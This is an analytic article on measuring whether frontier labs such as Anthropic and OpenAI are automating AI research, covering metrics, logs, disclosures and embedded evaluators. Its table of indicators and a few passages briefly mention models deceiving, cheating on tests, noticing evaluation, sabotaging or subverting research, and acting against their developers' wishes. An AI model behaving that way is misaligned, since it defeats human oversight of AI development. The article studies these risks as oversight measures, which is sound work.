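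The share of compute that goes to agents doing research is harder to inflate than a poll, because chips running those agents can't run experiments or serve customers at the same time. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the compute that serves customers, which helps separate automation from ordinary growth. The starting share also matters, because the 100-fold rise that OpenAI reported in its coding agents' share of research compute could mean going from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

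This share shows how much a lab expects its agents to contribute, not how much they actually do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests a more revealing measure: the compute spent on experiments designed mainly by AI compared with the compute spent on those designed mainly by people. A lab that gave most of its compute to experiments designed mainly by AI would evidently trust its agents' judgment.

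The figures are much more informative together. If a lab's pace of progress doubled and its spending on agents rose sharply, while its research staff and experiment compute grew no faster than before, AI would be the most likely cause of the speedup.

### Logs of a training run

The best evidence on autonomy would be a log of who or what proposed, coded, tested and approved every change that went into a training run. The lab would also estimate how much each change helped by training small models with and without it.

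Suppose a new training method combines 20 changes. Agents proposed 12 that each make training 1% more efficient, and people proposed eight that each make it 10% more efficient. Agents supplied 60% of the changes but only about 14% of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply). Toner and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

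The log must also show how often people changed or rejected the AI systems' proposals. Chan and colleagues want labs to list what AI systems may do without permission, such as starting a training run, but they note that approval can be a formality. A manager who rejected one in five proposals would still be directing the work, but if she approved 500 in a row without changing any, the systems would be nearly autonomous, whatever the lab's rules required.

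Logs are weaker evidence of whether models speed up the work. People might propose all 20 changes and still finish in half the usual time because agents ran the experiments.

### Delayed scores for internal models

Anthropic gave METR scores for three unreleased models. These scores mattered because, as thezvi argued, the released models alone could look like a single jump. A lab could publish such scores after a delay, along with the date when staff began using each model. With a six-month delay, Anthropic could publish the scores for all three models by about April 2027, and outsiders could then recalculate METR's 1.9x figure. Competitors would learn only how good a model had been six months earlier.

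Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and released models among the indicators that are easiest to collect now. A growing gap could mean that a lab is keeping its best research tool to itself, or that safety testing or a government review is taking longer, so the lab would also need to give the reason for the delay.

### The proposed indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some track how much AI research is automated, others the pace of progress, and others whether people can still oversee the work.

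| Metric | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on tests of AI research | Whether models could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's skill |
| 3. Staged sabotage | Whether oversight would catch a model told to do harm | It doesn't show whether models would do harm unprompted |
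| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Models may notice that they are in a test |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How fast the compute needed for a given score falls | Better data or larger runs can cause the same gain |
| 6. Staff surveys | Perceived gains, by task and team | People misjudge their own speed |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI influence over training runs, compute and releases | Staff may understate it |
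| 8. Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Software can't record thinking away from a screen |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work | Errors that got past review | Some errors never come to light |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by models to undermine research | Successful attempts may stay hidden |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Less need for staff, or a widening gap between them | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
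| 12. Distribution of compute | Chips moving to internal agents | Customer demand also shifts chips |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Machines replacing labor | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

Metrics 3, 4, 9 and 10 concern whether people would notice if the process went wrong, so they would not confirm or refute any version of the claim. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, and say they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rose.

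Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. Suppose AI does everything except choose the research direction, and that task limits how fast research goes. If AI took over that task too, AI's measured share of the work would barely rise, but research could suddenly become much faster.

The CSET report grew out of a July 2025 workshop with people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. It recommends three kinds of evidence: broad abilities such as handling long and messy tasks, benchmarks of AI research, and signs from inside companies. Toner and colleagues arrange the benchmarks as a ladder, from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas, then setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and they expect little data on those abilities until shortly before full automation.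 As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly models climb the lower part of the ladder.

### When the same data fit rival theories

Toner and colleagues warn that more data may not settle the argument, because people with opposite expectations can explain the same results. Their report describes four ways automation could develop. The last column of the table below gives the pattern that would eventually favor each.

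| Theory | What happens | Eventual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and its improvements build on each other | AI's share and the pace both keep rising |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the gains are too small to sustain acceleration | AI's share rises while capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the pace | The same human tasks hold up research year after year |
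| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Researchers' tasks keep changing, but people stay essential |

Anthropic's situation in late 2026 fits all four. Its pace has roughly doubled, agents lead about a quarter of its research and development, and METR found no serious bottleneck. Someone who expects a fizzle can reply that a bottleneck can't be seen until it starts to limit progress.

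The CSET report gives an example from 2025, when models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and expect someone to improve it soon.

The warning applies strongly to forecasts but less to the present, because a trial that withheld AI from some teams would measure this year's uplift regardless of which theory is right about next year.

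The two sides could test compounding by writing down their predictions in advance. At the current pace, counting from the end of METR's investigation, Anthropic would gain another 30 points on its capability index by about November 2027. If each 10-point gain has instead already been taking 20% less time than the one before, the last one took about 3.3 months, and the next three would take about 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7 months, ending around May 2027. Gaining the 30 points early should raise confidence in compounding, and gaining them late should lower it.

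### Which sources deserve the most trust

The main sources, from least to most reliable, are marketing posts, staff polls, system cards, securities filings, legally required reports, and outside evaluators with access. Reliability here means how hard it is for a company to mislead readers, and a more reliable source does not necessarily reveal more.

In a marketing post, the company chooses the example and the wording. Such a post can be enough to establish that models help with training, since that takes only one true case, but it can't establish how often they help.

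Readers can at least criticize a poll, because it has a question and a numerical result. In his Redwood Research article, Greenblatt recommends that an outside group survey staff at several labs in the same way. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a random sample.

System cards and risk reports contain more detail, but the company that publishes them still selects the evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

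Securities filings are better evidence because investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company says its models contribute to its research and development and warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models," according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that models could copy their flaws into later models in ways that are hard to detect.

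These statements are good evidence of assistance but poor evidence of anything stronger. Lawyers list risks broadly in filings, and a warning that something could happen commits the company to very little. thezvi reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement (RSI) the core of Anthropic's business plan, but a plan isn't evidence that the company has carried it out.

A prospectus could be more useful. Companies already track what they spend on chips and salaries, so they could easily report compute's share of research spending. Anthropic has disclosed few such figures. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the filing didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research.

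Legally required reports should rank higher still, because companies don't choose what those reports cover. At present they contain very little about whether labs are using models to improve training. Chan and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. That requirement doesn't cover how fast a lab's research is progressing.

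Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI does much to reveal how far labs have automated their research. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but the Act may not cover a lab's use of a model only internally and outside the EU.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may be more useful. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and it isn't illegal for a lab to double its pace.

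Stricter reporting rules could also do some harm. Workshop participants with government experience praised labs' willingness to share information informally, and a legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what the government hears. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest softer methods where possible, and two levels of reporting, with details for the government and a summary for the public. In its *AI action plan comment*, METR had already advised the US government to measure how much leading developers automate their research.

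### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A lab that seems to be speeding up will find it easier to raise money and hire researchers. The Miami Herald notes that Anthropic published its June essay on self-improvement three days after filing confidentially to go public.

But labs also have reasons to understate what their models do. Chan and colleagues mention fear of government intervention and suggest that researchers may not want to admit how much an AI contributed to an important decision. Evidence that AI systems work better without people could also alarm the public about jobs.

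These pressures conflict, so a reader can't correct for them just by lowering every number. At Anthropic, they conflict most sharply around a doubling of the pace, which is the warning threshold in its safety policy. An estimate just below that threshold, like the one Anthropic published in August, therefore deserves the closest scrutiny.

Missing figures are also hard to interpret. A lab may have left out a weak result, or it may never have collected the data, because careful measurement takes staff time and brings little commercial benefit.

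### The case for secrecy

Chan and colleagues accept part of the labs' argument that publishing details would help competitors. They rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a lab's resources and how productively the lab uses them.

A lab can disclose a lot without giving away its methods. It can publish growth rates instead of totals, wait six months before publishing, or report in confidence to a government or an auditor. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes a similar case for models that a lab uses only internally. Labs would disclose these models' dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether to scale up, without having to share everything about the models.

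Chan and colleagues also suggest industry-wide averages, which protect each company but can hide a speedup at a single lab. If one lab tripled its pace and four others didn't speed up, the average would be 1.4 times the old pace, and outsiders couldn't tell how uneven the change was. Averages are useful for following the industry, but a test of self-improvement needs figures for each lab.

### Evaluators inside the lab

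Outside evaluators can see confidential evidence without publishing it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions Anthropic sets for such evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish.

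Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only group at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. These terms look better than the November investigation's, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public. Sam McCandlish wrote that the two projects are separate, according to ETV Bharat. If the embedded team repeated the study under its own terms, it might be able to publish more of the evidence. That depends on how narrow the categories turn out to be, since Anthropic considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive.

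The embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Architecture could matter a great deal for self-improvement, because a better one is among the main things a research team can discover. A log that left out architectural changes would be an incomplete record of what AI had contributed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a public authority, and banks can't choose them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about independence for this reason, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access. Requiring labs to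 admit evaluators chosen by someone else would go further.

### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI has published a lot about how long its agents run, how often they succeed and what they work on. But it hasn't published the equivalent of what METR used at Anthropic, a long series of scores that included unreleased models, together with the main alternative explanations for a change in slope.

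To allow the same judgment, OpenAI would have to report scores on one fixed scale for its main models since early 2024, including internal ones, and the date when staff could first use each. It would also have to report how fast its training compute, experiment compute and research staff had grown, and what share of its compute went to agents at the start and end of the period. Growth rates would be enough, so OpenAI could keep its totals secret.

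OpenAI would then have to show where its improvements came from. It has already asked researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind recent models. A log of the changes in one training run, with an estimate of how much each improved the model, would be better evidence than the researchers' memories.

Someone outside OpenAI would have to check all this against internal records and be free to publish a conclusion the company disliked. OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators too, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That project studied whether agents inside the labs might act against their developers' wishes, so it didn't measure the pace of research.

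OpenAI's figures could be a cleaner test than Anthropic's. Part of Anthropic's speed-up may come from catching up after a slow start, whereas OpenAI built most of the record-setting models of 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI's rate of progress had also doubled, catching up would be a much less likely explanation.
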